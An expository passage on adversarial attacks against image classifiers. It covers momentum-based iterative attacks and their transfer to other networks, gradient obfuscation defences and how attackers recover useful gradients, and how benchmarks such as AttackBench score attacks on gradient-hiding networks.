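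Normalising the gradients makes each one count equally, whatever its original size. With $\mu = 0$ the method is the basic iterative method, and with $\mu = 1$, the usual setting, $g$ is the sum of the normalised gradients. Suppose these gradients for two pixels are $(0.6, 0.4)$, $(0.7, -0.3)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ over three steps. Without momentum, the second pixel goes up, down and up again. With momentum, the totals are $(0.6, 0.4)$, $(1.3, 0.1)$ and $(1.9, 0.5)$, so it goes up every time. A brief reversal, which may be peculiar to the source network, no longer changes the direction. The method needs no more gradients than the basic iterative method.

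The adversarial examples were computed on Inception v3 in ten steps, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the share of these images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
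| With momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

The first two rows repeat, on other networks, Kurakin and colleagues' finding that single steps transfer better than repeated ones. But with momentum, repeated steps transferred at least 40% more often than FGSM to each of these networks, so the advantage of single steps doesn't hold against all repeated attacks. Still, each undefended network other than the source resisted more than half of the images, and the defended network resisted over 90%.

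The defence in the last column is ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed to remedy the gradient masking they had found after single-step training. It adds examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, so changes to the loss surface of the network being trained can't weaken those examples.

The recent white-box rankings don't show which attack transfers best. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* both score an attack by how small its successful perturbations are on the network used to compute them, but the smallest perturbation that fools one network has the least margin for fooling another.

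### The need for informative gradients

Every per-instance method in both families needs a gradient that points towards misclassification. Replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits prevents softmax from making the gradient vanish, but it can't help if the network's own gradient is misleading.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can make gradients useless to an attacker. It can use an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels. It can add randomness, so that the gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Or it can pass the image through so many layers that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In each case, ordinary attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original image.

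Attackers can still recover a useful gradient when a defence obscures it. For an operation like rounding, the attacker runs the real operation in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth function with similar values in the backward pass. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. A change of variables can deal with vanishing or exploding gradients. Of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference, seven relied on obscured gradients, and these three techniques broke six of them completely and one partly. The techniques work with both gradient-ascent and surrogate-objective methods because they change only how the gradient is computed, not the objective or the step rule.

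Without such repairs, some attacks degrade much more than others on AttackBench's gradient-hiding network. The network's layers keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero, so the output can jump as the image changes. Auto-PGD still scored 92.8 or more under both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, in its original code and in AdvLib's. DDN fell to 83.2. DeepFool and two versions of FAB fooled the network on more than 90% of the images but scored only about 1, because the changes they found were far larger than necessary.

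This is probably because DeepFool and FAB estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient. When the output jumps, the slope at one point is a poor guide to that distance. DDN uses only the gradient's direction, and Auto-PGD under $L_\infty$ uses only its signs. The result also counts against the claim that FAB resists gradient masking, at least for masking of this kind.

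A score on such a network is also less trustworthy, because the best distances come from the same pool of gradient attacks. If all of them miss a close adversarial example, the best attack still scores nearly 100. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that its pool, which contains only gradient attacks, can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients, and suggests adding attacks that don't use gradients. Transfer is another check. Kurakin and colleagues' network, trained on single-step adversarial examples, failed more often on examples from an undefended network than on single-step examples computed with its own gradients.
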